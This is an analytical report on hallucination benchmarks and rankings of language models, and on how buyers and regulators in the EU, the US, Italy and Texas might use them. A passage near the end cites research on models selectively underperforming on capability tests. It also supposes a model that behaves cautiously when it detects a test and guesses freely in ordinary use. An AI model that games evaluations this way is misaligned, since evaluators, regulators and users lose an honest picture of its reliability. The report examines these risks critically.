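| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 37.2 | 51.8 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 |

The three Claude models rank in opposite orders on AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate and on HalluHard. In March 2026, Haiku had the lowest AA-Omniscience rate of any model listed, at 25%, while Sonnet had 47% and Opus had 60%. On HalluHard, Haiku had the third-highest rate of the 17 configurations tested, and Opus had the lowest of the three Claude models. A buyer who used the AA-Omniscience rate to choose among the three for writing referenced explanations would have picked the one with the highest HalluHard rate.

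Haiku did well on AA-Omniscience because it often declined to answer, a habit that may not carry over to long answers. When Fan and colleagues also gave models 350 short questions, the models abstained much more often than in the long conversations. Models were also better at declining questions about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest a model has usually seen traces of an obscure item, which gives it some chance of guessing correctly.

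The net score is a better guide to the Claude models, since it puts Opus (13) above Sonnet (0). But it does not match HalluHard's order across companies. For five of the larger models that both tests cover (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), the rank correlation with HalluHard is about 0.1 for the net score and −0.2 for the hallucination rate. Five models are too few to prove much, because a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The reasoning settings also differ, since the AA-Omniscience figures are for the highest setting and HalluHard used the defaults.

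#### The effect of web search

Web search changed the results more than the choice between the two leading models did. Without search, GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate was 6 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5's, but with search it was 8 points higher. When both used search, Claude did much better on research and medicine but much worse on programming. The two were close on law, where search made GPT-5.2 slightly worse.

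Search removed most of the citations to a wrong or non-existent source. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Claims that the cited source did not support also fell, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but remained much more common. Fan and colleagues note that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open. Claude's advantage may come partly from choosing easier sources.

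These results suggest that a buyer who relies on scores from short factual questions could overestimate how much web search reduces hallucination. GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, according to Fan and colleagues. Its successor, also with search, still had a hallucination rate of 38.2% when it had to write at length and cite its sources.

HalluHard also has weaknesses. Two postgraduate students checked the judge on only ten responses, all about research, containing more than 120 claims. The judge's verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched theirs 87.9% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. A 2-point gap, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, is too small to rely on with that much error in the judging. The tested models also date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

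Hallucination rates also change over the course of a conversation, which a ranking based on single questions cannot measure. In the subjects that required citations, the rates rose in later turns, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. In programming, the rate fell as broad requests narrowed to specific fixes.

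### The same question, asked again

Artificial Analysis asks each AA-Omniscience question once per model. That is enough to estimate an average, but an organisation that runs the same task every day also needs to know whether a model that answers correctly once will do so again.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test from Google, measured this with tasks that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt.

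Their main score estimates how often a model would get a whole family right if it attempted each of the four prompts four times. If c of the six attempts at a prompt were correct, the chance that four attempts drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The score for a family is the product of its four chances. With six correct attempts, the chance is 1. With five, it is 5/15, or a third. One mistake in the 24 attempts at a family therefore lowers its score from 100% to 33%.

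GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best net score on AA-Omniscience, ranked ninth with 73.7%. Three slightly older models show the mismatch more clearly, because they were nearly tied on the first version of AA-Omniscience.

| Model | AA-Omniscience net score | Right on a single attempt | All 16 attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|
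| GPT-6 Astra | 43 | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 42 | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

Much of this difference comes from images, which AA-Omniscience does not use. Mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and Fable 5.1 scored 46 points lower on families with images than on those without. Fable 5.1 also trailed on the mostly text-based mathematics and algorithm tasks, scoring 70.8% against GPT-6 Astra's 92.5%. Recalling expert facts and counting mugs are different abilities, so the mismatch does not show that either test is wrong. A buyer who needs a model to read forms or diagrams therefore learns little from its rank on factual questions.

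The test also shows that errors do not occur independently. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% error rate applied separately to each attempt, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It scored 92.4% because its failures were concentrated on a few prompts that it usually got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time. A buyer can find these prompts by testing each question once, but needs repeated runs to find the ones a model fails only sometimes.

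These scores don't show how often models make errors in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in their trial group had failed. People who tried the original prompts in the final set got 90.8% right, while Fable 5.2 got 93.4% on a single attempt at the full set. Google made the test, generated most of its images with Gemini and used a Gemini model as the judge, although OpenAI's models took the top two places.

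#### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is studying the consistency of chatbots that the public uses. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* says the charity wants to give people an independent assessment of which tools they can trust. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People, not automatic judges, assessed the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

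The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive questions. A test with fixed answers would often miss the mistakes they did make. Some presented outdated figures as current or overlooked a change in policy. Several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A few were clearly inconsistent, including one that abandoned a coherent answer.

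Asking the same 22 questions for about 70 days gives good evidence about consistency on those questions, but it does not make them representative of everything people ask. The main rankings use thousands of questions but give little or no information about how answers change from day to day.

### News answers and legal documents

Most people use models in finished products, with a search system and instructions that a model's rank may not reflect. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC examined such products in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or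 outdated information.

Gemini did worst in the audit, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share of any other assistant. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of Google's main models that year, both finished in the top four on FACTS Grounding. Poor sourcing was the main reason for Gemini's audit result, and FACTS Grounding cannot measure sourcing because it supplies the document.

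A legal test from Artificial Analysis, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, comes closer to professional work. It uses 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law from Harvey, a company that sells AI software to lawyers. A model works as an agent and produces finished documents, which three automatic judges grade against a list of criteria. The score for a task is the share of judges that mark every criterion as met. Version 1.1 also checks each document against the task's source files, and any material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero.

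This rule matches how a law firm might see the problem, since one invented precedent can spoil an otherwise good brief. Suppose all three judges pass a model's work on 48 of the 120 tasks, but 12 of those documents contain a material hallucination. The rule lowers the model's score from 40% to 30%.

The score is still not a hallucination rate. If a model has already failed a task by leaving out a required clause, inventing a precedent as well doesn't lower its score further. Two models could both score 30%, one because it invents facts and the other because its work is incomplete. A buyer could tell them apart by comparing their scores before and after the hallucination check. The test is also not part of the Intelligence Index, so a buyer who looks only at the headline number will miss it.

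### How people use rankings

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about rankings of language models. Five were doctoral students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student. The team recruited them through the University of Waterloo's computer science department and personal contacts. One team member conducted all the interviews, which lasted 30 to 45 minutes each, and coded the transcripts by theme.

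The paper reports that all eight distrusted rankings but still used them as rough aids. One described a ranking as a way to narrow the search before choosing. Seven of the eight said they chose models mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and seven relied heavily on trying models themselves.

The evidence does not fully support the study's central claim that researchers depend on rankings they distrust. Five of the eight participants knew little or nothing about these rankings before the study, so they could hardly have relied on them. Only three described using rankings to narrow down their options. The researchers also showed participants examples during the interviews, and participants may have formed some of their opinions then. The study provides better evidence that researchers can choose models without rankings.

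Seven of the eight participants wanted rankings to show costs, and five wanted separate scores for different tasks. Some asked for hallucination measures and for confidence intervals that would show which models really differ. All eight preferred sites where people vote on answers, such as Arena, to tests with fixed questions, but voters may reward a fluent answer without checking whether it is true.

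There is less evidence about corporate buyers. Sadeghi and colleagues write that companies often rely on rankings when they choose a model, but they interviewed no buyers, and the works they cite for this are mainly about how to build rankings. Artificial Analysis claims that thousands of enterprises consult its website daily, which shows that companies look at rankings, but doesn't show how often a rank decides a purchase or whether companies run their own tests first.

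### A choice between two models

A buyer can use published figures more effectively by deciding how much harm a wrong answer does. Let k be the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If a declined question counts as zero, the value of a model over 100 questions is

right answers − k × wrong answers

The net score on AA-Omniscience uses k = 1, which can hide a difference that matters to some buyers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, while Claude Fable 5 had 65.4% and 63.6%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions, and both models had a net score of about 43. Fable 5 was the better choice for any buyer who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

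#### Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon

The choice between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon involves a much larger trade-off. On the current AA-Omniscience questions, Fable 5.2 gets 79 in 100 right and about 12 wrong, so its value is 79 − 12k. Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has a hallucination rate of 4%. If its accuracy is A%, it gives 0.04 × (100 − A) wrong answers per 100 questions. The two models are equally valuable when

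k = (79 − A) / (12 − 0.04 × (100 − A))

The headline results from Artificial Analysis do not include Carbon's accuracy, but it can be at most about 65%, because Carbon's net score is lower than Fable 5.2's. The table gives the break-even k for that accuracy and for three lower ones.

| Carbon's accuracy | Carbon's wrong answers per 100 questions | Carbon is the better choice when k is above |
|---|---|---|
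| 65% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 4.1 |

Fable 5.2 is the better choice when k is below about 1.3, whatever Carbon's exact accuracy. This might be the case for someone who is collecting ideas and will check the good ones. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good (k = 10), Carbon is better at every accuracy in the table. At 50% accuracy, for instance, its value would be 30, while Fable 5.2's would be −41. For k between about 1.3 and 10, the buyer needs to know Carbon's actual accuracy to choose.

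The value of k depends on how well people check the answers. Suppose a right answer saves an employee 10 minutes, a wrong answer that a reviewer catches wastes 10 minutes, and one that gets through costs 200 minutes to put right. If reviewers catch every error, k is 1, which favours Fable 5.2. If one error in five gets through, k is

(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 200) / 10 = 4.8

which favours Carbon unless its accuracy is below about 34%. Two firms that do the same work could therefore reasonably buy different models because one has better reviewers.

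The calculation assumes the buyer's questions resemble those in AA-Omniscience, which are unusually hard. On easier questions, both models would probably give fewer wrong answers and decline less often, and the gap between them could shrink or reverse. The calculation also assumes the buyer gets the same service that Artificial Analysis tested. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 sent 9% of AA-Omniscience questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The entries for Fable 5.2 are labelled "Default Fallback", so its score may also combine answers from two models. A buyer whose software turns off the fallback, or whose questions trigger it more often, could see different results.

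### How many questions a buyer needs

The safest way for an organisation to choose a model is to test a few candidates on its own questions, using the same search tools, documents and instructions that employees will have. A ranking can help decide which models to test. The test has to be large enough to tell the candidates apart, and small trials often aren't.

Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of an organisation's questions and another on 10%. If each answered 100 questions, the first would make 5 errors on average and the second 10. But about one time in nine, the worse model would, by chance, make no more errors than the better one.

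If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of questions needed for each model is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one when the models are equally good. For error rates of 5% and 10%, that means

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

Smaller differences need far more questions.

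| Error rates to tell apart | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 7.5% | about 1,470 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,200 |

Testing both models on the same questions and comparing their answers one by one can reduce the number of questions needed. If half of the better model's errors are on questions that the other model also gets wrong, about 310 questions are enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. A buyer with only one candidate needs about 185 to tell whether its error rate is 5% or 10%.

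Asking 430 different questions gives a better estimate of a model's error rate than asking 43 questions ten times each. Repeated answers would show how consistent the model is, but a model that has learned a false fact will probably get the same question wrong every time. The sample should also match the mix of work the organisation does, because a model could have an error rate of 5% overall and 30% on the tenth of questions that concern tax law.

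Grading is likely to cost more than running the models. The two students who checked HalluHard's judge spent around ten hours on ten long research answers. At that speed, checking 430 answers from each of two models would take about 860 hours. Questions with short, known answers are much quicker to grade, and an automatic judge can handle longer ones if people check a sample of its decisions for each model.

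Even a well-designed test of this size reveals little about rare errors. If a model makes no mistakes on 430 questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. An organisation that asks it 10,000 questions a month could receive up to 70 wrong answers.

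## Can regulators hold laboratories to account with these rankings?

A regulator could use the rankings to decide which models to investigate or to check a company's advertising. The rankings are not reliable enough to establish whether a laboratory has broken a rule, and no authority appears to have relied on one. Official action on hallucination has mostly concerned what companies tell customers about errors rather than how many errors their models make.

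### What an accountability measure needs

Before penalising a laboratory for a bad score, a regulator has to know what harm the score measures, whether scores are comparable from year to year, and whether a failing result could be due to chance. The tester should be independent of the companies it tests. Companies should not be able to improve the score without reducing the harm, and failing should have consequences for them. The table compares the three main rankings against these requirements.

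| Requirement | AA-Omniscience | Vectara | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | Wrong answers to expert questions, all weighted equally | Summaries with unsupported content, however minor | None separate from accuracy; a wrong answer counts the same as no answer |
| Stable scale | Broken in October 2026 by new questions | Broken in late 2025 by new articles and a new prompt | Unclear, since the leading score fell between December 2025 and March 2026 |
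| Known error margin | Sampling error is easy to calculate | Sampling error is small, but the detector's error rate on this test is unknown | Published for the four tests but not for the overall score |
| Independence | Publisher sells services to laboratories | Publisher sells the detector and has ranked its own model | Google created it and ranks its own models |
| Resistance to gaming | Private questions, but declining lowers the hallucination rate | Private articles, but refusing up to 5% of them carries no penalty | Half the questions are private, but guessing carries no penalty |
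| Consequence for failing | Lost reputation or sales | Lost reputation or sales | Lost reputation or sales |

Which models pass depends on how a regulator defines harm. If a regulator capped the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at 10%, Gemini 4 Carbon would pass with about 4%, and so would the tiny LFM3-1.7B with 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 would fail with about 57%, although it answers 79 questions in 100 correctly. If the regulator instead required a net score of at least 65, Fable 5.2 would pass and the other two would fail. Neither rule identifies the model that does the most harm, because a wrong software version counts against a model as much as a wrong drug dose.

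A rank cannot serve as a legal limit, because some model always comes last, even if all are excellent. A fixed minimum score works only until the publisher changes the test. Most models scored lower when Artificial Analysis replaced its questions in October 2026, so a laboratory that met the minimum in September could have failed it a month later with the same model.

### The EU's rules on accuracy

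The EU AI Act's explicit rule on accuracy applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions to state that level and how the provider measured it. The article sets no numerical threshold, but it requires the Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks.

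The rule does not apply yet. Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 15 will not cover a general chatbot just because it hallucinates. A company that builds a hiring tool on a laboratory's model will have to declare the tool's accuracy. The company can't take that figure from the model's place in a ranking, because the tool adds its own documents and instructions and does a different job from the one the ranking tests.

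Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as GPT and Gemini. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later, with powers to request information and access to models. Laboratories can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission calls a voluntary tool. The code's safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models.

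That chapter does list a tendency to "hallucinate" among the traits that could contribute to a systemic risk, alongside discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. But the code singles out four other risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over models, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A laboratory that follows the code has to consider hallucination as a possible source of danger, but does not have to keep it below any particular rate.

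The code's standards for testing are more useful for judging rankings. They include using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance, keeping test data out of training, and showing that the results hold outside the test. The code also defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the laboratory. Under that definition, Google's FACTS could not count as an independent test of Google's own models. Artificial Analysis would have to show that its sales to laboratories do not make it dependent on them.

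### Truthfulness in US federal purchasing

The US government has made truthfulness a condition for the language models it buys. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House budget office memo dated December 11, requires federal agencies to write two principles, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking", into new contracts for these models. Under the truth-seeking principle, models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

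The memo's wording on uncertainty only partly fits hallucination. The questions in AA-Omniscience have well-documented answers, so when a model guesses wrongly, the reliable information is complete but the model lacks it. The general duty to be truthful would cover such an answer, but the memo doesn't specify how often a model may break that duty.

OMB's memo requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. OMB notes that model cards often include benchmark scores, but it does not require them to. Agencies can also request scores for honesty, or for accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. The memo does not name any ranking or set a minimum score.

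Vendors have considerable freedom to choose what evidence they give agencies. An agency that asked OpenAI for its GPT-5.5 system card would have received the results of the company's own test on flagged chats, but not the 86% hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis measured.

Under the memo, agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But without a pass mark, an agency and a vendor could disagree about whether a few false answers are a violation or normal for a language model.

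Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the two principles on to its contracting staff in a May letter. The memo excludes national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. In April 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly about hallucinations. DeepSeek's chatbot displayed the notice "Generated by AI, for reference only" in English, even when the user wrote in Italian.

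AGCM (2025) closed the case on 16 December without finding a violation, after DeepSeek offered commitments that the authority made binding. The decision became public on 5 January (Reuters, *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination' risks*, 2026). DeepSeek agreed to display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, another on the registration page, and a third with answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also agreed to translate its terms of use.

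DeepSeek promised to reduce hallucinations as well as warn about them. The text of its commitments, AGCM's *DeepSeek/Informativa su "allucinazioni"* (2025), describes filtering the training data, training on specially written questions and answers, penalising hallucinated answers during reinforcement learning, and giving the model live search. DeepSeek had 90 days to file a report showing that it had carried out these measures.

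Neither document gives a starting hallucination rate, a target or a test. The authority can check whether DeepSeek took the promised steps, but it has no agreed way to tell whether hallucinations fell. DeepSeek could also reduce the number of hallucinations by training its models to decline more questions. Breaking the commitments carries a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and the authority can suspend the business for up to 30 days after repeated breaches.

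HKU Business School rated DeepSeek's R1 above its V3 for factual accuracy but below it for faithfulness. To choose a target from such a public ranking, the authority would have had to decide which kind of error Italian consumers most needed protection from.

Two Italian regulators in the case also disagreed over who is responsible for such a standard. The communications authority argued that DeepSeek works like a search engine and so falls under the Digital Services Act, which the authority enforces. AGCM rejected this, partly because searching is optional in DeepSeek's chatbot. It pointed out that the chatbot answers "how are you?" as a conversation partner would, whereas Google returns results about a song by Dalida.

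In April 2026, AGCM announced in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* that similar cases against the French laboratory Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI had also ended in commitments. The authority reported that permanent warnings were in place but gave no figures on whether DeepSeek's models were hallucinating less. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, notes that the DeepSeek decision does not directly bind other AI companies.

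### Advertised hallucination rates in Texas

The Texas case concerned a hallucination rate advertised by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells hospitals software for summarising patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

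The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that a settlement was announced on 18 September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) reports that the company agreed to disclose such metrics clearly and conspicuously, and calls the settlement the first of its kind.

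Rates this low are very hard to prove. If a product made an error in exactly 1 summary per 100,000, a tester who checked 100,000 summaries would still find no errors about 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that level, a tester would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no errors. A perfect result on all 7,731 of Vectara's articles would establish only that the rate was below about 0.04%, nearly 40 times the advertised figure. It would also be weak evidence of how the product performs on medical records.

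An authority does not need a ranking in cases like this, because the company supplies the number and the authority asks for the evidence behind it. Other authorities are applying existing consumer law to AI. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes US states using rules on advertising, licensing and privacy. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports that the commission warned businesses in November that they are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. Under that guidance, a shop can be liable if its chatbot invents a refund policy, even if another company supplied the chatbot.

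These laws could apply to rankings when laboratories use them in advertising. A laboratory that advertised the lowest hallucination rate might mislead customers if the result came from a version they could not buy, or if the model got it by declining to answer most questions. Whether the claim was unlawful would depend on its wording and the country.

### What published results did in other fields

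#### The Gender Shades follow-up

Gender Shades, a 2018 audit, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It named three companies, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, and showed that their software made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the companies' updated software and also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

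All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points overall and by 17.7 to 30.4 points for darker-skinned women. Amazon's software had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women. Kairos's had an error rate of 6.60% overall and 22.50% for darker-skinned women.

The follow-up audit is good evidence that the named companies improved, but weaker evidence that the publicity caused it. The researchers measured Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody can tell whether those companies improved over the same period without being named. The follow-up also used the same photographs as the first audit, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would appear on other faces.

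Hallucination rankings are easier for companies to satisfy than the audit was, because a language model can improve its score by declining to answer, while software that labels every face it detects can't improve much that way. The audit also drew attention to a specific failure that affected an identifiable group, whereas a ranking publishes one more score for each of hundreds of models. The closest parallel is OpenAI, whose hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell sharply with GPT-6 Astra, but only about ten months after the ranking began.

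#### Surgeons' report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. Hannan and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported that New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Deaths also fell in some places that did not publish such rates, so publication may not explain all of the improvement.

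Some surgeons responded to performance reports by avoiding risky patients. *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (Schneider and Epstein, 1996) reports a survey of heart specialists in Pennsylvania. In it, 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

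Those answers are what doctors said about themselves and their colleagues. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied what happened to patients. They used national records from Medicare, the US health programme for older people, to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals but also led providers to select healthier patients. Overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

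A model's hallucination rate in Vectara's ranking falls when the model refuses articles it would have summarised badly, just as a surgeon's patient death rate falls when the surgeon turns away risky cases. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. If the surgeon operates on all of them, the expected death rate is 2.8%. Turning away the 20 riskier patients lowers it to 1%, although the surgeon is no better at operating.

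But a model is often right to decline a question. A risky operation may be a patient's best chance of survival, whereas an answer that is probably wrong usually has little value, and the user can look elsewhere. The comparison with surgery fits best when a model declines questions it would have answered correctly, as Gemini 4 Argon may have done with about 5 questions in 100.

This kind of avoidance is also much easier to detect in a model than in a surgeon. A report card includes only the patients who had surgery, and officials have to estimate how ill they were from medical records. The publisher of a ranking gives every model the same questions and knows exactly which ones each model declined. Publishing the share of questions each model declined would reveal most of the avoidance that report cards did not show.

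### The dispute over using rankings as evidence

Supporters of public comparison argue that it is currently the only outside check. Companies choose which internal results to release, and none of the four official measures described above produces a public error rate. Rankings cover many new models soon after release, at little cost to the public and without new legislation. Supporters consider an imperfect comparison better than leaving laboratories to report on themselves, and Gender Shades suggests that companies respond to bad publicity.

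Supporters are right that the rankings are the broadest outside check on laboratories, but calling them the only one is an exaggeration. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC audited news answers from four assistants, and Full Fact tests chatbots every day. Both efforts examine products that people use, which the rankings mostly do not. But neither covers hundreds of models, as the rankings do.

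The claim that rankings change how companies behave is harder to support. OpenAI's improvement with Astra is consistent with it, but ordinary customer demand for fewer errors could also explain the improvement.

Some of the best-documented criticism comes from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, who state their own views rather than the Commission's. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications on the shortcomings of AI tests and concludes that benchmarks are "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of giving policymakers assurance.

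Eriksson and colleagues are largely concerned with validity, or whether a test measures what its name suggests. In one case they describe, software that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance dropped by more than 20% on images without one. They also discuss "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general gain in capability as a gain in safety. A regulator that set a minimum accuracy on AA-Omniscience could encourage this, because a model can reach that minimum by storing more facts while still guessing just as often when it lacks the answer.

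The review also found poor documentation. One group of researchers examined 24 prominent language model benchmarks. Only 4 came with scripts for repeating the results, and no more than 10 involved repeated runs or reported statistical significance. Another group found that developers had reported overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models.

Defenders of the current rankings can partly answer the review's criticisms, because it covers work up to the end of 2024 and the current versions of all three are newer. Between them, the publishers of AA-Omniscience and FACTS now report repeated runs, comparisons of public and private questions, and margins of error. These steps address the complaints about documentation and chance better than the complaint about validity. The HalluHard results suggest that a model with a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience does not always have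 a low rate in long answers.

Critics also object that organisations with a stake in the results run the tests. Supporters can reply that these interests are public and that the results sometimes embarrass the tester, as when OpenAI's models took the top two places in Google's *Humanity's First Exam*. This reply may satisfy a buyer who can compare several sources, but it would be a weak defence in court, where a laboratory facing a fine could ask how much its rivals had paid the publisher for advice and private testing.

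Fines would also give laboratories a stronger motive to game the test. There is little evidence that they cheat on hallucination rankings today, but the only penalty for a poor score so far is commercial. Eriksson and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. They also describe experiments in which researchers got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous abilities. A model that detected a hallucination test could similarly answer cautiously during the test and guess freely in ordinary use.

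These objections are strongest against automatic penalties. If a laboratory's hallucination rate rose sharply between two models, a regulator could reasonably ask for its internal results and then run its own test. A mistaken ranking would then lead to some paperwork for the laboratory instead of a fine. Eriksson and colleagues' position allows this use, since they reject benchmarks as the sole or main form of assurance and call for standard ways to judge which ones to trust.

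### What an official test would require

Recital 74, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, offers a basis for an official test. It compares AI benchmarks with legal metrology, the rules that ensure shop scales and utility meters measure accurately. Inspectors can check a scale against a standard weight that doesn't change. Hallucination has no equivalent standard, so an official body would have to create and maintain one.

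A test that regulators could use would start with private questions written for particular uses, such as health advice or tax, with penalties based on the harm a mistake could do. Auditors independent of the laboratories and the testing body would check the questions, the reference answers and a sample of the judge's decisions. Some questions would stay the same between rounds to keep the scale stable. Laboratories would have to agree not to keep the questions that reach their servers, or let the regulator run the models on computers it controls.

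The results would list the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers separately. If the only requirement were a limit on wrong answers, a model could pass by declining to answer, so it would also have to answer a minimum share correctly. A second run that told the model to guess would show roughly how many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly. Telling the model how it will be scored makes the test less like ordinary use, so a regulator might want results with and without a stated penalty for wrong answers.

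Any limit would also need a margin of error. Suppose the law allowed wrong answers to at most 10% of questions, and the regulator wanted no more than a 5% risk of penalising a model that was exactly at the limit. With 3,000 questions, it should act only if the measured rate is above about 10.9%. With 300 questions, the threshold would have to be about 12.8%, and the regulator would fail to penalise a model with a true rate of 12% about two times in three.

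Mistakes by the judge can matter more than chance. If the judge catches every wrong answer but also marks 2% of the other responses as wrong, a model with a true rate of 9% would have an average measured rate of 10.8%. Even with 3,000 questions, the model would fail nearly half the time despite complying with the law. More questions would not solve this, so the regulator would have to measure the judge's error rate for each model and correct for it, or have people review every result near the limit.

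Finally, the regulator would need to test the product that customers use, because a search tool, hidden instructions or a fallback to another model can change a chatbot's answers. Inspectors could ask questions through ordinary accounts without identifying themselves, which would also make it harder for a company to supply a special version for the test. They would have to repeat the tests after major updates, because earlier results may no longer apply.
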